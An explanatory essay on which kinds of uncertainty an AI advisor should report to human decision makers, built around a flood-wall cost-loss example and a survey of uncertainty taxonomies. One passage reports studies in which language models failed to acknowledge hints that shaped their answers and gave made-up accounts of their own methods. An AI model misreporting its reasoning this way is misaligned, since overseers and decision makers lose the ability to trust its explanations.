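# What kinds of uncertainty an advanced AI should report to human decision makers

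## What a report of uncertainty is for

An uncertainty report is the part of advice where the advisor states how unsure it is, and about what. Weather services, intelligence agencies and climate scientists have written such reports for decades, and AI systems now write them too. Here, the advisor is an AI, and the decision maker is the person or body that makes the choice and answers for it. An AI that acts alone only needs to assess its own uncertainty, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out, but an AI that advises people must also report it. Reporting it matters because expert knowledge "has little practical value unless its recipients know how sound it is", as the decision theorist Baruch Fischhoff wrote in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012).

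People usually state uncertainty as a probability. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability that a coin will land heads. They readily say one half. He then tosses the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and repeat "50–50", although nothing random remains. Their answer describes what they know, and Spiegelhalter, who has seen the coin, would give a different one. Such a subjective probability measures how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. It can still be tested, since a person who gives 99% to things that keep failing to happen is a poor judge. In 1926 the mathematician Frank Ramsey connected such beliefs to action by deriving the laws of probability from a person's preferences among gambles.

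### The flood wall

Suppose a city must decide whether to build a flood wall. The wall costs $40 million and stops any flood. A flood without the wall costs $200 million. The expected cost of an option is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. With the wall, the expected cost is $40 million. Without it, the expected cost is $200 million × p, where p is the probability of a flood in the years the wall would cover. The two are equal when p is 40/200, or 20%, which is called the break-even probability. The wall has the lower expected cost only if p is above 20%.

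| Reported probability of a flood | Expected cost without the wall | Cost with the wall | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30 | 40 | No wall |
| 25% | 50 | 40 | Wall |
| 35% | 70 | 40 | Wall |

An advisor who reports 25% therefore favours building. If new evidence raises the estimate to 35%, the case for the wall grows stronger, but the city's decision doesn't change. A drop to 15% would reverse the decision, because it takes the estimate below 20%.

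Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977 and notes that the ratio of cost to loss is enough to characterise a user's decision. One forecast can therefore serve people who should act differently. In an example from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the chance of rain is 10%, and users take precautions only if their ratio is below 10%. The same arithmetic applies to checking an AI's answers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the example of an answer with a 30% probability of a fault. Reviewing it is worthwhile if the review costs 0.20 of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 0.40.

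In this model, the probability comes from evidence, which the advisor may know best, and the ratio comes from what the decision maker stands to lose. A smaller town downstream, where a flood would cost 100, has a break-even probability of 40%, so it is right not to build at the same reported probability of 25%. An advisor that reported only "build" would have assumed a ratio of its own. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) treats this as a gap that a language model should learn to recognise, where the evidence may support a probability but a missing utility (the value someone puts on an outcome) leaves the action undecidable.

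When a report mixes how likely an event is with how worried the experts are about it, readers have trouble separating the two. In October 2005, Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts how probable it was that H5N1 bird flu would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. Technology experts gave higher figures when asked the same question. Fischhoff favors the explanation that the technology experts had seen how worried the health experts were and inferred a high probability from that. But the health experts had good reason to worry even at 10%, because they expected the disease to kill 15% of those who caught it.

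A real wall may not prevent all the damage. If it would prevent only 80%, the expected cost of building becomes 40 + 40 × p, and the break-even probability rises to 25%, the same as the advisor's estimate. If a loss of 200 would bankrupt the city, so that the council counts it as 250, the break-even probability of a fully effective wall falls to 16%. Examining these assumptions may therefore be more useful than refining the flood estimate.

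### Calibration and the value of information

The break-even rule takes the reported probability at face value, which is safe only if the advisor is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen. If floods follow only 15% of an advisor's reports of 25%, cities that trust those reports will build walls that cost more than they save. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) includes the calibration condition when it states the rule, and does not use the theoretical threshold directly as its operating threshold.

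Experts differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches events. Philip Tetlock compared foreign policy experts' forecasts with what happened and found the experts generally overconfident, whereas Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rained on about 70% of the occasions when weather forecasters had given a 70% chance of rain. Fischhoff concludes that a reader needs the forecaster's record as well as the forecast. Building that record takes many cases, because neither one flood nor one dry decade can refute a reported 25% chance of flooding. Calibration is also not enough, because an advisor that gave every town on the river the regional average could be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone decide which towns to protect.

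The value of information is the most a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Information has value only if it might change the choice. At 25% the city builds and pays 40. If it knew whether a flood was coming, it would build only in the 25% of cases where one was, at an expected cost of 10. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 30 to the city, and no study can be worth more. A study that could not bring the estimate below 20% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the city would build anyway. Whether to wait for a study also depends on other figures, such as the cost of delay.

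### What a probability leaves out

Two advisors might both report 25%, one from eighty years of river records and the other by averaging two models that disagree. If the council must build tonight or never, and wants the lowest expected cost, it should do the same thing in both cases. This is a serious argument against elaborate uncertainty reports, and it is correct under its assumptions.

Councils usually have more than two options, though. They can wait for the snow survey, stack sandbags, buy insurance or lay foundations that could support a higher wall later. The reasons for the 25% then matter. The figure may reflect missing data that a survey would supply, or disagreement between models that no survey will resolve. The advisor may have misunderstood which part of town the council wants to protect. Its list of causes may omit the failure of a dam upstream. Fischhoff argues that decision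 makers who know the sources of uncertainty can guard against weak points, commission studies to reduce the uncertainty and design better actions.

Before the April 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet, two feet below what the levees could hold. *Lessons from the flood* (Associated Press, 2007) reports that the river reached 54 feet and drove most of the 60,000 people of Grand Forks and neighbouring East Grand Forks from their homes. In an account quoted by Chicago magazine, the forecaster Nate Silver says the service deliberately withheld its uncertainty from the public because it feared people would lose confidence in the forecast. Based on the service's past errors, Silver puts the chance of the river topping the levees at 35%.

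MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009) put the damage at about $3.5 billion and later government spending on levees and flood walls at about $400 million. If those figures are used as the loss and the cost of protection, the break-even probability is about 11%. The comparison is rough, since permanent walls take years to build and protect against many springs. But residents could have reinforced the levees or bought flood insurance, and very few bought insurance. The mayor of East Grand Forks told the Associated Press, "We relied on that prediction."

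So decision makers at Grand Forks first needed an ordinary probability, and a finer classification of uncertainty was not essential. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, finds that forecasters and officials concentrated on the most likely outcome and gave too little thought to the worst case, a second failure that a probability might not have corrected.

### Why the question is sharper for an AI

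A hydrologist needs an afternoon to write a page on model disagreement, and that effort keeps reports short. An advanced AI can attach half a dozen kinds of uncertainty to every sentence with almost no effort, but readers have no more attention than before. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could overwhelm leaders in a crisis with "a firehose of information".

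The AI may also know more than its reader, who then has little basis for judging it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) models a person who does not know exactly how an AI's predictions relate to the truth. Under that uncertainty, it is much harder to find a rule that makes real use of the AI's input and also guarantees a better result than ignoring the AI. Suppose the city's engineers estimate 10% and the AI estimates 25%. The council would build a wall if it fully accepted the AI's estimate, but not if it moved only a third of the way there, to 15%. The council needs to know how far to move, and the AI's claim that its evidence is strong helps only if the council has some reason to believe it.

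With a human expert, the natural next step is to ask for reasons. An AI will also give reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out before they answer. In one set of experiments, researchers inserted an answer into the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. An older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of lookup table, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits as taught in school.

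These models are now old, and Barez and colleagues note a warning that hint experiments can overstate the problem. They also want to keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring. The problem still applies directly to uncertainty reports. "I am unsure because the river records are short" is an AI's account of its own reasoning, and it could be a plausible explanation for a number that was produced some other way. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, fears that AI will give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". This is an opinion, not a finding, but dividing uncertainty neatly into named kinds could well add to that authority.

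### Four tests for a distinction

Because an AI can draw distinctions so cheaply, each one needs to justify its place in the report. Four questions decide whether it does:

1. Would two cases with the same probability but different labels call for different action?
2. Can the advisor produce the label reliably?
3. Will the reader understand it?
4. Can someone check it afterwards?

Whether the reason for uncertainty affects what officials should do depends on the decision at hand. A council should respond differently to "25%, because the records are short" and "25%, because spring rain is erratic" if it can order a survey, but not if it must vote tonight. Officials also need some information that doesn't change their choice but does change other actions, such as how they defend the choice in public or whether they publish a caveat. Fischhoff stresses that leaders should know how well supported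 their position is before opponents find its weaknesses. For details that matter to only a few readers, *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) recommends a layered report, in which a concise summary focuses on the decision and readers can consult the evidence and caveats behind it.

Whether reported uncertainty is reliable has to be measured, and one recent result is discouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied models that placed pieces in a joint task with a human helper and could ask questions instead of acting. The models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out. But when they placed a piece, the spread barely separated wrong placements from right ones, scoring between 0.55 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. A rule that flagged every placement with above-median uncertainty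 would have flagged 57–68% of the wrong ones but also 41–48% of the right ones, and a council that received such warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

Designers easily overestimate what readers will understand. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), only five of 44 coded remarks about the uncertainty display were positive, and one participant asked how the "forecast uncertainty" differed from the forecast. The study covered only one prototype, but Fischhoff thinks experts are too quick to blame the audience for misunderstandings. People have a feel for a 70% chance of rain, but many don't know whether the 70% refers to the share of hours with rain, the share of the area that gets rain, or the chance of any measurable rain at the weather station. Fischhoff suggests showing the message to a few people like its intended readers and asking them to paraphrase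 it.

Checking is hardest for the most important decisions, which a city may make only once in fifty years. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) argues that outcomes are an unreliable guide to whether a decision was good, and proposes judging decisions beforehand by their stated premises and standards of evidence. Similarly, an uncertainty label should imply something that people can observe. A label that is compatible with every later development protects the advisor from blame, but the council can't check it. If the advisor attributes its doubt to short river records, it should also state how much it expects longer records to change the estimate. Over many such reports, the council can compare those expectations with the revisions that follow.

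## How ignorance has been classified

There is no agreed list of kinds of uncertainty from which an advisor could pick its labels. Economists, psychologists, policy analysts and philosophers have each drawn up their own lists, often using the same word for different things. Knowing what each author wanted to explain makes the lists easier to understand.

### Risk, uncertainty and the weight of evidence

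In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight tried to explain why firms make profits. A firm that knows how often ventures of a certain kind fail can spread the losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, like rent. Its competitors can do the same, so these losses don't explain profit. Knight used "risk" only for unknowns that can be measured in this way, and "uncertainty" for those that nobody can measure or pool, which he saw as the source of profit.

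Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether similar cases can be grouped. Throws of a die are alike, so the chance of a six follows from reasoning alone. Buildings differ, but an insurer can count how many of a given class burn each year. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such class to count and must rely on an estimate. A flood advisor with a long record of comparable springs can count cases as the insurer does. If the council asks whether one ageing dam upstream will hold, the advisor must rely mostly on an estimate, as the manufacturer does. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, since no two buildings are quite alike and every judgement has some precedent.

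Knight conceded that when someone faces only a single case, "there is no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty. He then added reservations, one of which matters for AI advice. Even if a situation is unique, the person judging it has usually judged many other kinds of situations, and those decisions form a group of their own. Similarly, an AI advisor that has never assessed a particular dam may still have a record on thousands of other questions.

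Readers still disagree about what Knight meant. Townsend et al. (2024) interpret his "true uncertainty" as uncertainty about what is possible, and statistical uncertainty as uncertainty about what is actual. On that reading, the manufacturer's problem is an incomplete list of outcomes more than a missing number.

John Maynard Keynes made a different distinction in the same year. In *A Treatise on Probability*, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its "weight" depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight. Keynes compared two urns, one containing equal numbers of black and white balls and the other containing unknown proportions, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both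 cases, but the conclusion has more weight for the first urn.

Greater weight of evidence often comes with a narrower margin of error, but Keynes showed that it doesn't always. Suppose a quantity may be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. The weight has gone up, but the remaining values may be more spread out than before. So an advisor that signals good evidence only by giving a narrow range will sometimes mislead.

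Keynes was unsure whether any of this had "much practical significance". He found it hard to think of a clear case in which the weight of evidence should affect a decision, and he saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The value of information provides such a principle. The city should stop when no affordable study could change its choice. But to apply this, the advisor has to say what a study might find, and the weight of the existing evidence is only a rough guide to that.

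### The case for a single scale

Some theorists concluded that these distinctions were unnecessary. In *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey examined Keynes's theory before presenting his own account of partial belief. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the most influential argument that one probability scale is enough. Bradley and Drechsler's *Types of Uncertainty* (2013) describes a strong form of this view as the default in statistics, economics and philosophy.

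Suppose someone can rank any two options, ranks them consistently, and ignores outcomes in which both options give the same result. Savage proved that, if they also meet a few technical conditions, they will choose as though they had a single probability for each event and a single value for each outcome, and picked the option with the highest expected value. This applies even if they claim to have no probability. For example, a council that declines to name a figure but builds the wall is acting as though the chance of a flood were at least 20%.

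In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. The cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer or throw it away. To choose, the cook needs the probability that the egg is rotten, and the reason for the uncertainty makes no difference.

The flood advisor can include most of its doubts in the calculation this way, without labelling them. If one river model gives a 15% chance of a flood, another gives 35%, and the advisor trusts them equally, the combined probability is ½ × 15% + ½ × 35% = 25%. If the wall is equally likely to prevent all the damage or only 60% of it, the advisor can treat it as a wall that prevents 80%, which has the break-even probability of 25% calculated earlier.

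A single number also stops a regress. Williamson (2014) writes in *How Uncertain Do We Need to Be?* that levels of uncertainty "escalate" however a forecaster expresses them. If the advisor replaces 25% with a range of 15–35%, the council can reasonably ask how sure the advisor is of the 15 and the 35.

This is a strong case, and Knight and Keynes come close to granting it for a single decision. Its weakness is that Savage's calculation assumes a complete table of the options, the possible states of the world and the consequence of each option in each state. Bradley and Drechsler point out that a decision maker can be unsure about every part of that table, including which states and options exist, what follows from each option and how much each consequence matters, as well as which rule to use for choosing. Savage knew this and confined his theory to "small worlds", in which people can list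 every contingency in advance. He admitted that even planning a picnic was too complicated to treat in full.

Bradley and Drechsler therefore classify uncertainty by where it sits in the table:

- State uncertainty is about which state is the actual one. Will the river flood?
- Option uncertainty is about what an option would lead to. Would the wall hold?
- Ethical uncertainty is about how much a consequence matters. How bad is it to lose the view of the river? The word covers anything the decision maker cares about and is not limited to morality.
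- State space uncertainty is about whether the list of states is complete. Could the town flood in some way that nobody has thought of?

Each kind of uncertainty varies in severity. It is mild if the evidence supports a precise judgement, severe if the evidence supports only a partial or imprecise one, and complete ignorance if there is no relevant evidence.

A strict Bayesian would convert all uncertainty into state uncertainty. The advisor can split "flood" into "flood, and the wall would hold" and "flood, and the wall would fail". But it then needs a probability that a wall that doesn't exist would hold, and it may have less evidence about that than about the river. It can also add a state called "something else", but it has no good basis for assigning that state a probability or a cost. Bradley and Drechsler compare this to sweeping dirt from one part of a carpet to another, where it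 makes a bigger mound. They suggest that total uncertainty is conserved, though only "in a very rough sense", and offer no way to measure it.

The Bayesian answer works well for the wall, since engineers can estimate its strength from how other walls have performed. It works less well for "something else", and it fails for the river view if the council hasn't yet decided how much the view matters, because evidence about the river can't determine that.

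### Smithson and Kerwin

The psychologist Michael Smithson came to the subject with a broader question, because he was interested in how people create and maintain ignorance as well as how they reduce it. Smithson, in *Ignorance*, defines it from an observer's standpoint: A is ignorant, in B's view, if A disagrees with or seems unaware of ideas that B considers valid. A and B may be the same person. His tree of 1989 looks like this, with examples from the flood wall added:

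- Error (lacking knowledge or holding false beliefs)
  - Distortion
    - Confusion: someone reads the gauge at the wrong bridge.
    - Inaccuracy: the gauge reads two feet too low.
  - Incompleteness
    - Absence: ten years of river records are missing.
    - Uncertainty
      - Probability: a flood is likely but not certain.
      - Ambiguity: "protect the centre" could mean the shops or the old town.
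      - Vagueness: the crest will be "48 to 52 feet".
- Irrelevance (ignoring things)
  - Untopicality: nobody thought the dam was part of the question.
  - Taboo: the dam's inspection file is secret.
  - Undecidability: nobody could settle the matter as true or false, even in principle.

An advisor can't report its own individual distortions, because it would correct any it knew about. If it knew that a gauge read two feet low, for example, it would adjust the reading. It can warn that gauges of that type often read low, but that warning states an ordinary probability. The labels "confusion" and "inaccuracy" are therefore mainly for an auditor to use, or for the advisor when it reviews its earlier work.

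The irrelevance branch is more useful because it separates what nobody knows from what the advisor was not allowed to learn, a distinction missing from Savage's table. If a security rule kept the advisor from reading the inspection file, it would be misleading to report that "the condition of the dam is unknown", since the inspectors know it and the council could ask them.

Smithson later added "conflictive uncertainty", which arises when sources contradict each other. He and other researchers found that people often regard it as worse than other kinds of ignorance, especially if the sources are experts. A council may therefore hesitate more over a 25% estimate based on two models that disagree than over one based on sparse data, even if both estimates justify the same decision.

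The philosopher Ann Kerwin reached a similar list from medicine. Her 1993 abstract, reproduced in *Taxonomies of the unknown* (2019), lists things we know we don't know, things we don't know we don't know, things we don't know we know (tacit knowing), errors, taboos, and denial (things too painful to know). In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made part of this list famous by speaking of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. He left out tacit knowing, which may be the easiest kind of ignorance to cure. For example, a council may be able to learn which culvert blocks every spring by asking a maintenance worker.

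Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on severe uncertainty, take Rumsfeld's known unknowns to be the cases in which people can measure the probability. That merges two different distinctions, Kerwin's and Knight's. Faber, Manstetten and Proops (1992), in *Humankind and the Environment*, separate them with an example. A racegoer has odds in mind for every horse. The racegoer also knows that bad weather could cancel the races, but has never put a probability on this known unknown. Then the racegoer arrives to find that the course has become a shopping mall, a possibility that had never crossed their mind.

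### Schemes for policy advice

Faber and colleagues call the racegoer's three situations risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, gets four categories by asking two questions, one about the probabilities and one about the outcomes:

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes disputed or poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| Firm basis for probabilities | Risk | Ambiguity |
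| No firm basis for probabilities | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling's ambiguity would cover a town that accepts the 25% but argues over whether a wall that hides the river counts as damage. Smithson uses the term for a phrase that has several distinct meanings. Bradley and Drechsler follow the economists and use it for evidence too thin to give a precise probability. An advisor that calls the flood risk "ambiguous" could therefore mean any of these three things, and should say which in plain words.

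*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) sets out the scheme most familiar to modellers, which describes each uncertainty along three dimensions. Its location is the part of the model where it arises: the context (what the model includes and what question it answers), the model's structure or software, its inputs, its parameters or its final output. Its level ranges from statistical uncertainty, through scenario uncertainty (analysts can describe possible outcomes but not their probabilities) and recognised ignorance, to total ignorance. Its nature is either lack of knowledge or inherent variability. Dutch guidance from the same year (RIVM/MNP, 2003) includes a matrix with these three headings.

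Even without subdivisions, five locations, three reportable levels and two natures give 30 combinations. Walker and colleagues admit that filling in the matrix can take considerable effort, and that one input may belong in several boxes. They also warn that a box doesn't show how much an uncertainty matters, because ignorance about a minor component may be irrelevant to the result. Measuring this requires a separate sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary each input and record how much the output changes.

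Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, are more critical of Walker and colleagues' scheme. They object that it adopts the modeller's viewpoint, so it omits doubts about goals and values that may be the most important of all. They also object that it doesn't link its classes of uncertainty to methods for dealing with them, and that listing uncertainties separately encourages readers to assume that their effects add up, when in many models they interact. Walker and colleagues had accepted the first objection in advance by limiting their scope. The second is more damaging because the scheme is meant to support decisions.

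Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz took another approach with NUSAP, a notation for writing down a single estimate. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the flood estimate, the numeral might be 25, the unit per cent chance over the life of the wall, and the spread plus or minus 10 points. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree is an account of how the advisor produced it. The pedigree would distinguish a 25% based on eighty years of records from one based on two conflicting models. Experts have to judge pedigree qualitatively. A better pedigree doesn't guarantee a smaller spread because, as Walker and colleagues note, research sometimes uncovers unsuspected complications.

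David Spiegelhalter and Hauke Riesch (2011) sort uncertainty into five levels by how far it lies outside a model. The first three are uncertainty about which event will happen, about the model's parameters, and about which model to use. The last two are the known and unknown inadequacies of the whole modelling exercise. An advisor can usually include the first three in a probability such as 25%. For the last two, it has to judge how good the evidence and the modelling are.

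### The flood wall in three schemes

None of these authors wrote about this flood wall, so some of the placements below are open to argument.

| The advisor's doubt | Smithson | Walker and colleagues | Bradley and Drechsler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be heavy spring rain? | Probability | Input, statistical, variability | State, mild |
| The river records are short | Absence | Parameter, statistical, lack of knowledge | State, mild or severe |
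| Two river models disagree | Conflictive uncertainty | Model structure, scenario, lack of knowledge | State, severe |
| Would the wall hold? | Probability | Model structure, scenario, lack of knowledge | Option |
| How much does the river view matter? | No clear place | Left to policymakers | Ethical |
| Is a cause of flooding missing? | Absence | Context, recognised ignorance, lack of knowledge | State space |

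Smithson's tree puts the rain and the wall in the same place, since both are questions of whether something will happen. Bradley and Drechsler separate them, which is better for the council because doubt about the rain affects the 25%, while doubt about the wall affects the break-even probability that the council compares with that figure. The city can also pay for a stronger wall, but it can't change the rain.

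Walker's scheme is more useful for distinguishing the short records from the disagreeing models. Bradley and Drechsler class both as state uncertainty, and the two may be equally severe. But a search for old flood marks could extend the records, while it might do nothing to resolve the disagreement between the models.

The river view shows why it matters who is uncertain. To the advisor, the council's priorities look like a fact it could learn by asking or predict from past votes. Bradley and Drechsler find this view of ethical uncertainty plausible for someone choosing a car, who may already prefer speed to safety without having worked it out. In harder cases, they doubt that people already have a finished set of preferences to discover. An advisor that predicts the council's priorities could therefore make a decision that the council has not yet made.

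### Which distinctions matter for a choice

Researchers keep proposing new schemes. The *Introduction* by Andreoletti and colleagues presents one by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson with eight major types, and De Villiers (2025), in *Ignorantics*, offers a taxonomy of deliberate and unconscious ignorance for organisations. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list names that different fields use for closely related ideas, including "state space uncertainty" in philosophy, "bolts from the blue" in management and "Knightian uncertainty" in research on entrepreneurs. They found few attempts to work out how these ideas fit together.

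A new scheme for classifying ignorance rarely replaces an old one, partly because the schemes sort by different things. Walker's locations and most of Spiegelhalter and Riesch's levels sort by source. Walker's levels sort by severity, as do the schemes of Stirling and of Faber and colleagues. Knight's test of whether cases can form a group sorts by remedy, because pooling cases makes a risk manageable. A distinction that Smithson takes from the sociologist Matthias Gross also sorts by remedy, separating ignorance that people know how to overcome from knowledge of what they can never find out. Smithson and Kerwin also sort by who is ignorant and whether they know it.

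For a council, how the ignorance could be remedied matters most, because that determines whether a survey could help. Who is ignorant also matters, since that determines whom to ask.

The severity of uncertainty matters in some decisions. Walker and colleagues contrast Captain Cook, who could chart his course around the world years in advance, with Lewis and Clark, who knew they would meet forks in unexplored country but not where. Travellers like Lewis and Clark need a plan they can change on the way. For the city, that might mean building foundations that could carry a higher wall. A council that must vote tonight on one fixed design needs to consider severity only if it also wants to guard against the estimate being wrong.

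Knowing the source of an uncertainty mostly helps the people who build the model. Walker and colleagues, for example, recommend their scheme for deciding how to divide a project's resources. The label "parameter uncertainty" helps a modeller decide where to work next, but a council can't use it without also knowing what that work would cost and whether it could change the decision.

The advisor would group the six doubts in the table quite differently if it sorted them by what the council could do about them. More river data won't settle whether this spring will be wet. Old flood marks may lengthen the records, and engineers can test the design of the wall. The council itself has to decide how much the view is worth. An outside reviewer might notice a missing cause, though nobody can promise that. The two models may still disagree however much the city spends.

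## Chance and missing knowledge

Engineers and machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty, such as that from erratic spring rain, to chance or to variation that more knowledge of the kind considered would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty, such as that from short river records, is attributed to missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The words come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge.

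The audience's doubt about Spiegelhalter's coin is aleatoric before the toss and epistemic once the coin lies covered, although the number stays at 50%.

In the United States, a committee on earthquake hazards told analysts to treat uncertainty from chance separately from uncertainty from missing knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, and to show users the epistemic part in full. According to *Treatment of Uncertainty*, from the National Academies Press, much or even most of the effort in such an analysis would go into the epistemic part. An AI advisor could do that work easily if it can tell the two kinds apart.

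### The usual formula

In machine learning, the split usually starts from entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 bits when p is 25%, and zero when the outcome is certain. Now suppose the advisor has several models of the situation, each with its own probability for the event, and trusts each of them to some degree. Then

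total entropy = average entropy within the models + mutual information between outcome and model

The total is the entropy of the combined probability. The average within the models is the unpredictability that would remain if the advisor knew which model was right, so researchers call it the aleatoric part. The mutual information, which they call the epistemic part, is how much learning which model is right would reduce the entropy on average. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, take this version from a 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies the same formula to language models.

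Uncertainty about a coin flip can be entirely aleatoric or entirely epistemic. If the advisor knows that a coin is fair, it has only one model, which gives heads a probability of 50%. The entropy within that model is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric because there is no doubt about which model is right. If the advisor knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks both equally likely, the combined probability of heads is still 50% and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But each model gives one outcome a probability of 100%, so the average entropy within the models is zero and the whole bit is epistemic.

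| What the advisor believes | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The coin has two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The coin may have any bias, all equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| One flood model gives 15%, the other 35% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| One flood model gives 25%, the other 75% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The flood estimate of 25% is about 95% aleatoric, even though it averages two models that differ by 20 points. A study that settled which model was right would still be worth up to $5 million to the council. If it knew the answer, the council would build at 35% and pay $40 million, and it would not build at 15% and would expect to lose $30 million. The average is $35 million, which is $5 million less than the cost of building now. In the last row of the table, the epistemic part is almost five times as large, but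 both models give probabilities above the break-even point of 20%. The council would build whichever was right, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

The formula therefore can't tell the council whether to commission a study, because entropy takes no account of costs.

### Where chance ends

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin toss as a case where no additional context or training data would let a language model do better than 50%. But someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict its fall better than chance, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. Uncertainty about the toss is therefore aleatoric if the model leaves out the physics and epistemic if the model includes it.

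*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that people can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty by measuring additional features. An advisor that predicts floods only from the date can't tell which springs will flood, and a longer list of dates won't help. If it also learns the snow depth, it may be able to separate many of those springs into risky and safe ones.

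A single estimate can also combine chance with missing knowledge. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers use historical data to estimate how much it varies, and limited data leave that estimate uncertain. An estimate of how much spring rain varies, based on an eighty-year record, is uncertain for the same reason.

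Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the accepted definitions contradict each other. They list seven schools of thought and test some of them on very simple cases, including the coin with two heads or two tails. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would say it is at its maximum for this coin, because the two models disagree completely. Those who define it by how many models remain plausible would say it is close to zero, because the advisor has ruled out every bias except two. Under their definition, it would be greatest for a coin that might have any bias. The formula in the table ranks these two coins in the opposite order.

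Both sides are measuring something real. A single toss will correct the forecast for the two-headed or two-tailed coin, even though that forecast could hardly be further from the truth. The forecast for the coin of unknown bias is probably closer, but it would take many tosses to estimate the bias accurately. A decision maker would want to know both how far off a forecast may be and how much evidence it would take to correct it, and the phrase "high epistemic uncertainty" conveys neither clearly.

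Kirchhof and colleagues' other main example is error in the model itself. Suppose an advisor assumes that the river's crest rises in a straight line with snow depth, when the true relationship is a curve. More data will not remove the error, because no straight line fits the curve. Some researchers therefore count it as aleatoric, meaning irreducible within the chosen class of models. Others say it is not aleatoric, because the advisor could use a curve instead. Calling the error "chance" may discourage people from looking for a better model.

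*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In its example, a hidden switch is either on or off. All the training data come from a region where the switch has no effect and outcomes are fair coin flips. The advisor has to predict an outcome in another region, where the switch fully determines the result. By the usual formula, all of the advisor's uncertainty is epistemic. No amount of data from the first region will reduce it, but one observation from the second will remove it.

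Young concludes that there are three cases to distinguish: chance, missing knowledge that more of the same data would supply, and missing knowledge that only a different kind of data would supply. From a single number for epistemic uncertainty, decision makers can't tell whether to collect more of the same data or a different kind. For the city, another ten years of ordinary river levels might improve the flood estimate a little, but they would reveal almost nothing about how the old dam would behave at a level the water has never reached. An engineer's inspection might provide some of that information.

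Young points out that some working systems automatically request more samples of the usual kind wherever their epistemic estimate is high, in answer to the anticipated objection that nobody takes "reducible with more data" so literally. Checking calibration won't expose the problem, because an advisor that reports 50% in Young's example is perfectly calibrated.

### The labels as a statement of intent

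The best-known defence of the split accepts most of this criticism. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper for engineers who assess the reliability of structures, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Chabridon (2020) summarises their position in lecture slides, saying that the split is more the analyst's choice than a fact of nature, and that it is useful for reducing uncertainty in the near term and for being transparent with decision makers.

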